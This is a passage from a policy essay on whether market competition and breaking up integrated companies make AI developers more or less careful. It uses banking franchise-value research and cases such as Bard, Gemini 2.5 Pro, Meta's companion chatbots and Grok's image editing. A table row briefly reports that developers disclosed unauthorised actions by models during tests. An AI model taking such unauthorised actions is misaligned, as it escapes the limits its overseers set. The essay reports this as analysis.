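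A firm gains by cutting a corner when the immediate gain exceeds the added chance of failure multiplied by its franchise value, which is the present value of its future profits. Suppose an early release would bring a developer $8 billion and add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that ends the company. If its franchise value is $1 trillion, the early release has an expected cost of $10 billion, so the developer waits. If competition halves its future profits, the expected cost falls to $5 billion and the developer releases early.

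### A bank that can gamble

*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models this idea with banks that compete for deposits. Each bank chooses between prudent loans, which earn a steady return, and a gamble that earns more if it succeeds but bankrupts the bank if it fails. The gamble earns less on average, but it can still attract the bank because deposit insurance repays savers when the bank cannot. A regulator closes any bank that fails, and the bank loses all its future profits.

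The bank stays prudent as long as

π_G − π_P ≤ (1 − θ)·δ·V_P

The left side is how much more profit the bank expects this year from gambling (π_G) than from lending prudently (π_P). On the right, 1 − θ is the chance that the gamble fails, V_P is the value of the profits a prudent bank would earn from now on, and δ is how much the bank values a dollar next year compared with a dollar today.

Suppose δ is 0.9, prudent loans earn 8 percent, and the gamble has an 80 percent chance of earning 12 percent and a 20 percent chance of ruining the bank. The bank's choice then depends on how much interest it has to pay savers.

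| Interest paid to savers | Yearly profit from prudence, per $100 | Expected profit from gambling | Gain from gambling this year | Expected loss of future profit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.00 | $5.60 | $2.60 | $5.40 | Prudence |
| 6.4% | $1.60 | $4.48 | $2.88 | $2.88 | Either |
| 7% | $1.00 | $4.00 | $3.00 | $1.80 | Gambling |

As the interest rate rises from 5 to 7 percent, the value of staying in business falls from $30 to $10 per $100 of deposits, while the gain from gambling barely changes from row to row. Banks that compete hard for savers push the rate up, and Hellmann and colleagues prove that with enough competition every bank gambles.

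Requiring banks to put more of their own money at risk can either discourage or encourage gambling. A bank loses more if its gamble fails, but its own money is expensive to raise, so the requirement also reduces its future profits and gives it less reason to protect them. The second effect is larger for a bank that cares enough about the future. In the example above, at a given interest rate, a higher requirement makes gambling more tempting once the bank's own money costs it more than about 18 percent a year.

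Hellmann and colleagues recommend combining such a requirement with a ceiling on the interest banks may pay depositors. A bank that plans to gamble earns more on each extra deposit than a prudent bank does, so without the ceiling it would outbid prudent banks for savers. Limiting the number of banks would also raise franchise value, but the remaining banks could still bid against one another.

An expensive safety floor for AI could have the same drawback as the requirement on banks. Developers would have less future profit to protect, so they might take more risks with anything the floor did not cover. The nearest equivalent of the interest ceiling is a rule on pace that applies to all developers, because it limits the kind of competition that rewards the least careful firm.

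### Evidence from American banks

American banking had few serious problems for decades after the government introduced deposit insurance in the 1930s. The failures came in the 1980s and included a savings and loan crisis that cost an estimated $180 billion. To explain the delay, Keeley (1990) proposed in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* that new competition had reduced banks' franchise values, and that banks had responded by holding riskier assets and less capital.

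An earlier version, Keeley (1988), tested this on 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. According to Hellmann and colleagues, Keeley found that reforms that increased competition coincided with lower franchise values and more bank failures. But much else changed in American banking in those years, and a weak economy could have lowered both the value of banks and the quality of their loans.

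Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, found a better way to separate cause from coincidence. For most of the twentieth century, American states kept out banks from other states. Between 1982 and 1995 they lifted these bans in an irregular order, often for one neighbouring state at a time. California, for example, admitted banks from Arizona in 1987 and from Nevada in 1989.

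Each opening affected some banks more than others, because banks tend to expand into nearby markets. A bank in southern California faced a greater threat from Arizona's banks than one in northern California did. Jiang and colleagues could therefore compare banks in the same state and year that faced different amounts of new competition, so a statewide recession or new law could not explain the result.

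Their sample covers 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. They estimate that moving a bank from little competition (the 25th percentile) to a lot (the 75th) raises its risk, measured by how much its share price moves from day to day, by 48 percent. Its franchise value falls by 44 percent, and its profits also fall. Banks facing more competition also earned more of their income from activities other than lending and made more loans to new customers. The results held for small banks and for banks that made no acquisitions. The journal version, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023), reaches the same conclusion.

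This is strong evidence that competition makes banks riskier, but less direct evidence about breakups. Jiang and colleagues measured competition by how easily new rivals could enter. When they used a standard index of banking concentration in each state, they found no significant link with risk. A horizontal breakup changes concentration, while opening a closed market is more like creating a neutral compute layer that lets new developers in. They also measured risk by swings in share prices, and larger swings don't necessarily mean that a bank will fail.

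Franchise value also seems to matter less when other safeguards are strong. In *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, Furlong and Kwan (2005) studied American banks from 1986 to 2003. In the earlier years, franchise value was low on average but clearly restrained risk-taking. Its effect later weakened, even though franchise value rose substantially. They point to stricter capital rules and to investors who charged risky banks more for loans as reasons.

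They also mention a kind of franchise value that gives a bank no reason to be careful. Investors may pay more for a very large bank because they expect the government to rescue it. That raises its market value, but the bank does not expect to lose the extra value when a gamble goes wrong. An AI developer whose products are too important to switch off could be in the same position, so its market value may overstate what it has to lose.

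### When market power makes banks riskier

Boyd and De Nicolò (2005), in *The theory of bank risk taking and competition revisited*, objected that models like this one include banks' competition for savers but leave out their competition for borrowers. A bank with little competition can charge high interest on loans, and borrowers who owe more have a reason to take bigger risks.

Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose between two projects. One pays $125 with a probability of 98 percent, and the other pays $126 with a probability of 92 percent. If the chosen project fails, it pays nothing and the business does not repay the loan. At 5 percent interest, the owner expects to keep $19.60 from the safer project and $19.32 from the riskier one, so chooses the safer one. At 12 percent, the figures are $12.74 and $12.88, so the owner chooses the riskier one. By charging more, the bank has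 raised its chance of losing its money from 2 to 8 percent. In this account, more competition makes banks safer because it lowers the interest rates they charge.

*Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) tested the franchise-value hypothesis on about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries from 1993 to 2004. In both groups, banks in more concentrated markets were more profitable but also more likely to fail, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Jiang and colleagues' method is better for showing cause and effect, because the American sample here covers only one year and concentration can itself result from earlier failures. But the finding still deserves weight, because concentration is what a horizontal breakup would change.

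*Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (Martinez-Miera and Repullo, 2010) shows how both effects can operate at once. Lower interest rates on loans make each borrower less likely to default, but they also reduce the income from borrowers who do repay, which the bank needs to cover its losses. For example, a bank funded entirely by deposits that pay 2 percent can survive defaults by up to 7.3 percent of its borrowers if it charges 10 percent on loans, but only 2.9 percent if it charges 5 percent, assuming that borrowers who default repay nothing. In the paper's model, the drop in defaults is usually the larger effect when there are few banks and the loss of income when there are many, so the risk of failure first falls and then rises as competition increases.

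That curve does not show that a few more developers would make the AI industry safer. Its falling part depends on borrowers who take bigger risks when their debts grow, and AI developers have no close equivalent to those borrowers. The part about income applies more easily to AI, since a developer with a thin margin has less money to repair a mistake or delay a product. Carletti and Hartmann concluded in a survey presented in 2001 that the supposed trade-off between competition and stability in banking does not generally hold.

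### Airlines, garages and oil wells

Evidence from other industries bears more directly on physical safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, and the pattern was clearest among smaller airlines. All of the airlines had to meet federal safety rules, so minimum standards did not remove the influence of profits.

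The airline results fit two explanations. A profitable airline has more to lose from a crash, which is the franchise-value hypothesis, but it also has more money for maintenance and training. If the extra money explains the results, a court breaking up an AI company could protect safety by giving the separated developer a large cash reserve. If the fear of losing future profits explains them, the reserve would help only to the extent that the developer stood to lose it in a disaster.

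*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined private garages that test vehicle emissions in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage a driver chooses. Across 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages, garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

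Here competition gave customers what they wanted but harmed everyone else. AI developers could face similar pressure if customers want a model that refuses fewer requests. The garages resemble the outside assessors in the proposed FRONTIER Act even more closely, since each developer would choose its own assessor. A law could avoid this problem by having the government assign assessors.

Small firms pose another problem, because they may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose an accident would do $50 billion of damage, and a $200 million safeguard would make it one percentage point less likely. The safeguard is worth $500 million to society. A company with $100 billion would have to pay for all the damage, so it has a reason to buy the safeguard. A company with $5 billion would go bankrupt and lose only that amount, so the safeguard would save it just $50 million on average, and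 it is financially better off not buying it.

Companies sometimes take advantage of this limit. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, found that as American companies became liable for diseases that appear years after exposure, small firms multiplied in hazardous industries. They attributed this to large companies moving dangerous work into firms with little to lose. A court-ordered breakup could have the same effect if it put the riskiest part of an AI company into a business with few assets.

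*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) suggests a remedy. Texas began to require oil and gas producers to arrange financial cover for the damage they might cause, which made it harder to avoid paying through bankruptcy. Small producers then did less environmental harm and produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. A breakup order could similarly require a separated developer to carry insurance, or keep its former parent liable for some years. That would work for accidents that an insurer can price, but no company, however large, could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that Gan and Polborn model.

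### Future profits that depend on winning

The hypothesis can apply even to AI companies that lose money, such as SpaceX's AI business, because franchise value depends on the profits a company expects in the future. Investors have valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, so both have a great deal to lose, whatever their current profits.

The more serious difficulty is that much of this value depends on winning the race. A bank in the model by Hellmann and colleagues keeps its future profits by staying prudent, whereas an AI developer that waits may lose them to a rival. If developers are racing for future profits, larger profits increase both the reward for speed and the loss from a disaster.

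Suppose the winner of a hypothetical AI race will earn profits worth $1 trillion. A developer that waits has a 50 percent chance of winning. Rushing raises this to 55 percent but adds a 3 percent chance of a disaster that destroys the whole company. A developer with other valuable businesses would lose those too, so it has more reason to wait.

| The developer's other businesses | Expected value if it waits | Expected value if it rushes |
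|---|---|---|
| None | $500 billion | $534 billion |
| Worth $2 trillion whoever wins | $2,500 billion | $2,474 billion |
| Worth $2 trillion, but a quarter less if it loses the race | $2,250 billion | $2,255 billion |

The developer with no other business does better by rushing. Doubling the prize would not change this, since it would double both figures in the first row. Only profits that do not depend on the race favour waiting, and in this example a developer needs about $1.1 trillion of them before it prefers to wait. Similarly, in Gan's formula, the hurdle for waiting falls when the contested prize is a smaller share of everything at stake.

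This is probably the best argument from franchise value for leaving integrated companies whole. A disaster with Gemini could damage Google's search, advertising and video businesses, which a separate Gemini company would not have. But the last row shows how easily this advantage disappears. If people start asking a chatbot the questions they used to type into Google, Google would lose much of its search business by losing the race, so it would have as much reason to hurry as anyone. Amazon's online store and Meta's social networks may be better protected from this, though neither company is among the four leaders.

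Even a very valuable company counts only its own losses. If a model helps a criminal attack a hospital, the patients bear most of the harm, and the developer considers that harm only as far as it expects lawsuits, lost customers or a ban. Franchise value, the value of a company's expected future profits, therefore restrains a developer much more when failures are public and traceable to one company than when damage appears slowly or nobody can trace it.

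A catastrophe could also destroy careful rivals, whereas one bank's failure rarely destroys other banks. This further weakens the incentive to be careful, on top of the hazard externality. The developer in the earlier example could earn $8 billion from an early release but has $1 trillion of future profits to protect. If there is a 30 percent chance that a rival will cause a catastrophe whatever this developer does, those profits are worth only $700 billion on average. The expected loss from an early release then falls from $10 billion to $7 billion, which is less than the $8 billion gain, so the developer goes ahead.

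### Whether a spun-off lab could afford to wait

Some opponents of separating DeepMind from Google argue that a lab inside Google can justify its funding by gradually improving search, advertising and phones, and by producing research that makes the company look good. Google's advertising revenue can fund the lab while it does this work. A separate lab, they say, would have to sell something soon, and might turn to the military or business tools that Google has been slower to offer. They add that monopolies are often complacent about exploiting their own discoveries.

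Google's history gives some support to the idea that high profits make firms more careful, since it was OpenAI, which had no advertising income, that turned Google's transformer into a mass-market chatbot. But Google stopped waiting once it had a serious competitor, and merged its two AI laboratories within months of ChatGPT's release. Advertising income may have allowed Google to wait mainly because no competitor threatened that income yet.

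A lab's cash is easier to measure than its patience, and it limits how long the lab can delay a model. Suppose a separated lab spends $24 billion a year, earns $12 billion and starts with $18 billion in the bank. It can last 18 months, so delaying a new model by six months uses up a third of its remaining time. As the money runs out, the lab also has less to lose. Hellmann and colleagues describe a similar problem in failing banks, which economists call gambling on resurrection. A bank close to ruin makes a risky bet because success could save it and others will bear most of the loss if it fails. A lab with three months of cash left and a nearly finished model would face much the same temptation.

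An independent lab can still be well funded, though. Anthropic has large cash reserves and could survive a six-month delay far more easily than the lab in the example, while Alphabet, an integrated company, now spends more cash than its businesses bring in. The argument applies best to a lab that has no reserves or guaranteed customers when it separates from its parent.

Supporters of separation can also reply that a poorer lab would move more slowly, because it would have less money for compute and its leaders might care more about safety than the executives of a large technology company do. This is plausible for a small lab far behind the leaders. A lab close to the front could instead find new investors, who would expect to get their money back.

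A breakup order could reduce the danger by requiring the parent to provide several years of funding and to buy the lab's models at an agreed price. The public would be safest if the funding did not depend on how quickly the lab released its next model. Milestones like those attached to Google's investment in Anthropic could encourage a separated lab to hurry, depending on what they required.

### Data that would settle the question

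Nobody has yet shown whether AI developers test for longer when they are richer. To find out, researchers would need to know how long each developer planned to test each model, how long it actually tested, and which known problems remained at release. They would also need to know how much cash the developer had at the time, how fast it was spending, and how much income it expected. Developers already have records of most of this, and a regulator could ask for them in confidence.

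Researchers could copy the approach of Jiang and colleagues and look for events that changed one developer's finances but not its rivals', because rich and poor developers differ in many ways besides money. Candidates include Nvidia's decision in August 2026 to cut its financial backstop for OpenAI, and Anthropic's share sale in November. If OpenAI's testing became shorter after August while testing at other developers stayed the same, that would support the hypothesis. With so few developers, a study would have to cover many releases and count minor incidents as well as serious ones, as Rose did with airlines.

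Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and now Anthropic all trade publicly, so researchers could estimate how much each company stands to lose from a safety failure by measuring how far its market value falls when the news breaks. If the shares hardly move after a serious incident, investors do not expect the company to lose much future profit, and a high valuation gives it little reason to be careful.

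## How product divisions press on model releases inside integrated companies

Advertising income can give a lab time to test its models, but protecting that income can also be a reason to hurry. If Google Search loses users to ChatGPT, its managers need a competitive model quickly, and they work for the same chief executive as the people who test that model. Critics of integrated companies think this makes releases less safe.

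### How lost users lead to an earlier release

A lab inside a larger company often does not make the final decision on a release. Its safety staff describe the risks, product managers explain when they need the model, and senior executives settle any disagreement between them. Those executives are responsible for the whole company's income, so they weigh the model's risks against losses elsewhere in the business.

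Suppose a lab inside an integrated company wants another month of testing. Releasing now would cost the lab $200 million on average in repairs and lost customers, while waiting would cost it $50 million in sales, so an independent lab would wait. But the company's search division expects a month's delay to cost it $800 million, because some users will switch to a rival's chatbot and never come back. For the company as a whole, waiting costs $850 million and releasing costs $200 million, so the executives release the model.

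A lab can be under pressure to hurry without anyone ordering it to. If a product division announces a launch date, the lab has to fit testing into the time left. If executives judge the model team by how long people use a chatbot, any safeguard that makes the chatbot refuse more requests counts against the team.

Product managers may also work inside the lab. Google moved the team behind its Gemini app into Google DeepMind in October 2024. Tulsee Doshi, a product vice-president there, described the trade-off between a model declining to answer, answering with care, and going too far in Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026). Asked what justified Google's capital spending, Doshi talked first about what Gemini could do for billions of ordinary users, which she said made Google different from other labs.

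### How existing users multiply a flaw

Suppose a new model gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 conversations, and each user has one conversation a day. A million users would have 10 such conversations a day, and 500 million would have 5,000. If engineers needed three days to fix the flaw, the totals would be 30 and 15,000.

A large company can also use its size to find flaws early. If it gave the model to 1 percent of its users first, it would see about 50 incidents on the first day and could fix the flaw before the other 495 million people encountered it. A division afraid of losing users has less patience for such a staged release.

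In May 2024 Google put AI-written summaries above search results for users across the United States, and some recommended putting glue on pizza or eating rocks. Google cut back the feature within weeks. It said the summaries had broken its content rules in fewer than one in 7 million searches that showed one. At that rate, a billion different searches with summaries could produce about 140 violations.

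### Bing and Bard in 2023

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, using a model from OpenAI. The company had hurried to win users from Google and had few search users to lose, since Bing had only about 3 percent of the search market. Microsoft told investors that each extra percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Within days, testers found that the chatbot could insult or threaten them in long conversations. Microsoft said that very long chats confused the model and that it had not fully foreseen people chatting for entertainment. On 17 February it limited conversations to five questions.

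Google had far more to lose, since search advertising brought in about $162 billion in 2022. It announced its chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's launch and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tested Bard had called it a liar and warned that its scuba diving advice could kill someone. It also reported that reviewers had concluded Bard was not ready, and that Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on responsible AI, overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited experiment. Bard is the clearest example of a product division's fears leading to a release, because Search was under threat and the reviewers who judged the risks did not make the final decision.

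### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing safety report

In July 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish a safety report with every major model more powerful than those already available (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it made similar promises and agreed to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, played in assessing its models. It then released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a report. The dates below come mainly from TIME.

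| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model without a safety report |
| Within days | Offered it to all of its hundreds of millions of free users |
| 3 April | Explained that the report was missing because the release was "experimental" |
| 16 April | Published a short document with a brief section on safety |
| 28 April | Added 17 pages with the results of specific tests |
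| Late June | Published a longer report |

Google said that it and outside experts, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had tested the model before release, and told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its promises was "inaccurate". But the institute received the model only after 25 March, so its findings could not have delayed the release. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that 60 British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust in August.

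The published tests found significant improvements in areas such as hacking, but none that were dangerous yet. Google published its results late and gave a government tester late access, but there is no evidence that it skipped its own tests or that either delay caused harm.

It is also unclear whether a product division was responsible. Google said it wanted to get the model to more people as soon as possible, but no published document shows that Search or another division set the release date. OpenAI, which has no older business to protect, published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as for Google's first document. General competition between developers could explain both delays.

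Google's safety reporting improved in November 2025, when it published safety documents for Gemini 3 at release and said that the British institute had received early access. Gemini 3 was also the first Gemini model that Google put into Search on the day of release, though at first only for paying subscribers in the United States. Closer links with Search therefore did not prevent better safety reporting.

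### Meta's chatbots and minors

Meta's decisions about chatbots are easier to trace because New Mexico's attorney general obtained internal messages through a lawsuit about child safety on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the messages.

In January 2024, shortly before Meta released chatbots designed for companionship, its head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18. Meta's global head of safety agreed. According to a summary of a 20 February meeting, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted to loosen the rules staff had proposed and emphasise choice and "non-censorship". In March an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that leaders of the generative AI group had refused and said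 the decision was Zuckerberg's.

Meta's written rules, which ran to more than 200 pages, also allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta removed the passages in August 2025, after a reporter asked about them, and called them an error. Senator Ed Markey wrote to Meta that it had disregarded his 2023 request about chatbots and young people. In January 2026, two years after the internal objections, Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it could build a new version.

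Meta accuses New Mexico of choosing documents selectively. It points out that the same messages show Zuckerberg saying younger users should not have sexually explicit chatbots and adults should not be able to create romantic characters under 18. The documents cited in the filing contain only other people's accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted and nothing he wrote himself.

Even so, the messages show that safety staff asked for a specific safeguard and did not get it. The resistance came from the leaders of the AI group and from Zuckerberg, so the messages do not show that the managers of Facebook or Instagram pressed a reluctant model team.

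A trial over teenagers' use of social media produced more direct evidence about usage figures. In August 2026 a former Meta data scientist told a jury about a proposal to turn on Instagram's take-a-break reminder by default. Meta rejected the proposal because of its effect on core metrics, according to *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The reminder did not involve an AI model, but the same concern could easily count against a chatbot safeguard.

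That week, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The payment is about an eighth of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. A penalty of that size could make Meta more careful with chatbots too, but it came years after many of the decisions that led to it.

### Grok on X

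xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, merged with the social network X in March 2025. The most detailed account of what followed is by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, who interviewed more than half a dozen former employees. That spring Grok was far behind ChatGPT in the rankings of popular apps, and Elon Musk began to promote a new measure of success, "user active seconds". xAI released flirtatious AI companions and relaxed its rules on sexual material. For most of 2025, the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as helping users build cyberweapons, had two or three people.

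Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Some struggled to work out which xAI team to contact. People working on X and xAI told CNN, for a January 2026 report republished by the television station KEYT, that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted publicly. X's filters were also poorly suited to the problem, because they recognised known illegal images and Grok was making new ones.

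In December 2025 the company added Grok's image editing to X for anyone with an account. Users could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to undress the person. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group's head told The New York Times (2026) that earlier tools of this kind had never been so widely distributed or been part of a large platform.

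The company first limited image editing to paying users. On 14 January 2026 it said it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such images in the separate Grok app. Average daily downloads of Grok from 1 to 19 January were 72 percent higher than over the same days in December. The flawed release quickly brought in users, long before any penalty would come.

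SpaceX bought xAI in February and now faces lawsuits over these events. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia alleges that the companies left out standard safeguards to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users. SpaceX's AI business says that it acted promptly when people misused the tool and that such images have no place on Grok or X. New Mexico sued on 1 December and named Musk personally, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). The courts have not yet ruled on these claims.

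In Grok's case, the model business wanted more users and the safety staff at the social network objected, which does not fit the idea of a cautious lab under pressure from a product division. X gave xAI an audience for Grok's output, but an independent xAI would have had just as much reason to loosen its rules, perhaps more.

### Brand, review and other income as restraints

Google also owns mass-market products, but its chatbot had much stricter rules on images of people than Grok did, as The Spokesman-Review noted, so integration alone cannot explain what happened on X. A company with popular products also has a reputation to protect, which sometimes leads it to delay a release.

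Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the general public. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, told employees that Google had to be more cautious than a startup because it had more reputation to lose. Two months later, with ChatGPT growing quickly, Google announced Bard, which used a version of LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public six weeks after announcing it.

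Integrated companies have also withdrawn or postponed AI features:

- In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people, after it produced historically inaccurate ones, and kept the restriction for about six months.
- In June 2024 Microsoft postponed Recall, a Windows feature that saves regular pictures of a user's screen, because researchers had shown that attackers could steal the data. Most users waited until April 2025.
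- In October 2025 Microsoft's head of consumer AI, Mustafa Suleyman, ruled out chatbots for erotica, a market that xAI had already entered.

Microsoft and Google could make these decisions partly because their income did not depend on the features. Established internal review seems to have helped less. Outside researchers, not Microsoft's own reviewers, caused the delay to Recall, and Meta's lawyers and chief ethicist approved the rules that later embarrassed the company.

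A company may also protect its best-known product more carefully than the rest. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained in a letter to Google that Gemma, its model for software developers, had invented criminal allegations against her, while the flagship Gemini had not. She concluded that Google had left out safeguards it knew how to build. That is possible, but Gemma is also much smaller than Gemini, and smaller models tend to make more factual mistakes.

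Concern for its brand, like the fear of losing future profits, restrains a company mainly when its failures are public. Few users would notice if Google shortened a test of whether a model can help hackers. None of the delays above was a response to a catastrophic risk, so they are weak evidence that a valuable brand would make a company careful about one.

### What would change if the lab were separate

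A separate lab would no longer share the search division's losses, but its customers could still pay it to release models early. In the earlier example, waiting is worth $150 million to the lab and an early release is worth $800 million to the search business. The search company could offer the lab a $300 million bonus for early delivery, and both companies would be better off if the lab accepted. The search company could also threaten to buy its next model from a rival, in which case the lab could lose the whole contract.

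Microsoft's work with OpenAI shows that a contract does not always protect a lab's safety process. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India before the companies' joint safety board had approved it. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it. OpenAI was a separate company with its own managers, but Bing's managers still got the model to users before the review.

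Separation could still weaken the pressure. A lab with many customers depends less on any one of them, and a regulator could read the contract and forbid bonuses for early delivery. The contract could also let the lab postpone a release without penalty. An integrated company could make a similar promise to its lab, but the chief executive could change it at any time.

The product company would also have to decide whether it wanted the model. If X and xAI had had different owners, X could have refused Grok's image editor or demanded better filters first. X's managers might have accepted the tool anyway, since traffic was rising, but they would have been considering only X's interests, not xAI's effort to catch up with ChatGPT. Splitting the companies would not be enough without different owners, because Musk controlled both X and xAI before they merged.

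Separation would have less effect on the size of a model's audience, because Google Search could put a separate lab's model in front of just as many people.

### Records of release decisions

Company records could show how often product divisions shorten testing. For each model, researchers would need the lab's first proposed release date, any later changes to it, who asked for those changes, and which planned tests staff didn't finish. If a company moved up release dates and dropped planned tests just after its search or social-media division reported losing users, that would be strong evidence of pressure.

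Researchers could also compare models within one company. Suppose a lab usually completes 95 percent of its planned tests for models sold only to software developers, but 70 percent for models that go straight into its parent's products. That would suggest the products cause the haste. The opposite result would suggest that concern for the brand outweighs pressure from the products. The share of planned tests completed is a better measure than the number completed, because a company may plan more tests for a product with a billion users.

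Most of the internal evidence has come from lawsuits and former employees. The Virginia and Oregon cases rely heavily on news reports, according to Rankin, but the states could now seek internal messages, as New Mexico did with Meta. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer alleged that the company had fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). These sources mostly reveal decisions that went wrong. To find out whether integrated companies hurry their labs more often than they hold them back, a regulator would need records of every release, including those a company quietly postponed.

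## How integrated and independent developers compare on safety

Developers publish enough about their safety work for outsiders to score and compare them. The integrated companies Google, Meta and xAI score worse on average than the independent developers OpenAI and Anthropic, as would be expected if integration made companies less careful. But Google scores much closer to OpenAI than to Meta or xAI, and some independent developers in China and Europe score worst.

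### How the ratings work

The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts graded the developers in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities, harm already done and plans for controlling future AI. Each expert graded only areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the six areas. A score of 4 is an A, 2 is a C, and anything below 0.7 is a fail.

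The index leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored both in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They examined the safety frameworks of 12 companies, the documents that explain how each company manages catastrophic risks. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria, which were based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A definite commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider".

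| Developer | Structure | Overall safety score, July 2026 | Grade for risk assessment, July 2026 | Framework score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | Independent | 2.28 (C) | C+ | 33% |
| Google | Integrated | 2.01 (C) | C+ | 20% |
| Meta | Integrated | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | 21% |
| Z.ai (China) | Independent | 0.88 (D-) | F | – |
| Alibaba (China) | Integrated | 0.87 (D-) | F | – |
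| xAI | Integrated | 0.65 (F) | D- | 16% |
| DeepSeek (China) | Independent | 0.47 (F) | F | – |
| Mistral (France) | Independent | 0.33 (F) | F | – |
| Microsoft | Integrated | – | – | 18% |
| Amazon | Integrated | – | – | 18% |
| Magic (United States) | Independent | – | – | 11% |
| Cohere (Canada) | Independent | – | – | 8% |

Among the five American developers in the index, the two independents average 2.47 and the three integrated companies 1.33, a difference of more than a full grade. With the four foreign developers included, the averages are 1.32 for independents and 1.21 for integrated companies. Independent developers' scores then range over 2.3 points, about twenty times the gap between the averages. The framework scores have a similar pattern, with Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead but Magic and Cohere below every integrated company in the table.

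DeepSeek and Mistral may be poor guides to what an American breakup would produce, because they work under different laws and their models trail the leading ones. Excluding them leaves only five companies to compare.

The two ratings are also not fully independent, because the institute's experts used SaferAI's indicators and evidence when they graded safety frameworks. Both ratings depend mainly on what companies choose to publish. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested the models' own safeguards and also found that the OpenAI and Anthropic models did better than the Google and xAI ones.

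### The public record since 2021

| Measure | OpenAI and Anthropic | Integrated companies |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened a safety framework | OpenAI, April 2025; Anthropic, February 2026 | xAI, August 2025; Google and Meta, by June 2026 |
| Released a model or tool without its safety report | OpenAI (Deep Research), February 2025 | Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro), March 2025; xAI (Grok 4), July 2025 |
| Agreed to testing by the US government | Both in 2024, with new terms by May 2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 |
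| Disclosed unauthorised actions by models during tests | Both, summer 2026 | Meta, by August 2026 |
| Held back a whole model | Anthropic (Mythos), April 2026; OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.1 Astra), August and September 2026 | Google (LaMDA), 2021 to 2023 |

Independent developers signed testing agreements earlier than integrated ones and have more often held back models because of dangerous capabilities. The two groups have similar records on safety frameworks and late reports.

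### Promises that depend on rivals

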